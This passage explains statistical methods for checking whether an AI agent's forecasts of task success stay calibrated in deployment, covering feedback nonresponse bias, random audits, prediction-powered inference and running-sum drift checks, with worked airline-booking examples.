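Voluntary feedback comes from an unrepresentative minority. Chen and colleagues had ratings for only 1,747 of more than 36,000 sessions, about 5%. Rated sessions had noticeably more user messages than unrated ones, although the other 14 features compared differed little. Differences in who responds can badly distort measured calibration. Suppose 7,000 of 10,000 bookings succeed, and 3% of customers with successful bookings give feedback, compared with 10% of those with failed bookings. Only 210 of the 510 responses (41%) then describe a success, so a correct forecast of 70% appears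 29 points too high.

A random audit avoids this problem. If staff check 200 randomly chosen bookings, the estimated success rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The audit has to include runs the agent rated safe, and it has to handle runs that a monitor stopped separately from the rest.

Evaluators can make an audit more precise by adding a cheap automatic judgement of every run, using a method called *prediction-powered inference*. In its simplest form, the estimated success rate is

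$$\hat s=\bar y_{\text{audit}}+\bigl(\bar f_{\text{rest}}-\bar f_{\text{audit}}\bigr),$$

where $\bar y$ is the success rate according to staff and $\bar f$ the success rate according to the automatic judge. If staff find 60% successes in the audit, and the judge reports 72% there and 70% elsewhere, the estimate is 58%. Comparing the judge with staff on the same runs corrects its leniency, provided that the audited runs are a random sample. Chen and colleagues used this approach to compare versions of a coding agent and narrowed their intervals by almost 40%, but their labels came from users who chose to give a rating.

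### Noticing when calibration changes

An airline can monitor the share of runs at each forecast every day, because this needs no outcomes. As the payment fault shows, it also needs a steady supply of audited runs. One simple method adds up forecast minus outcome over those runs. If the forecasts are calibrated, the total stays near zero, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\sum_i c_i(1-c_i)} .$$

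One way to check calibration in deployment is to add up the forecast probabilities of success and subtract the number of runs that succeeded. For 100 independent runs, each with a forecast of 70%, this total has a standard deviation of 4.6 if the forecasts are calibrated. If the real success rate has fallen to 55%, the total will be about 15, more than three standard deviations from zero. Someone who checks the total every day needs a stricter limit than someone who checks it once, because each check is another chance of a false alarm.

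The airline should also record the model version, harness, tools and type of task for every audited run, and start a new total whenever anything but the type of task changes. Otherwise a long record of good forecasts from the old setup could hide a large error in the new one. Judging by the HotpotQA experiment, a new recalibration curve may need only 25 to 200 labelled runs, but they have to come from the new setup.
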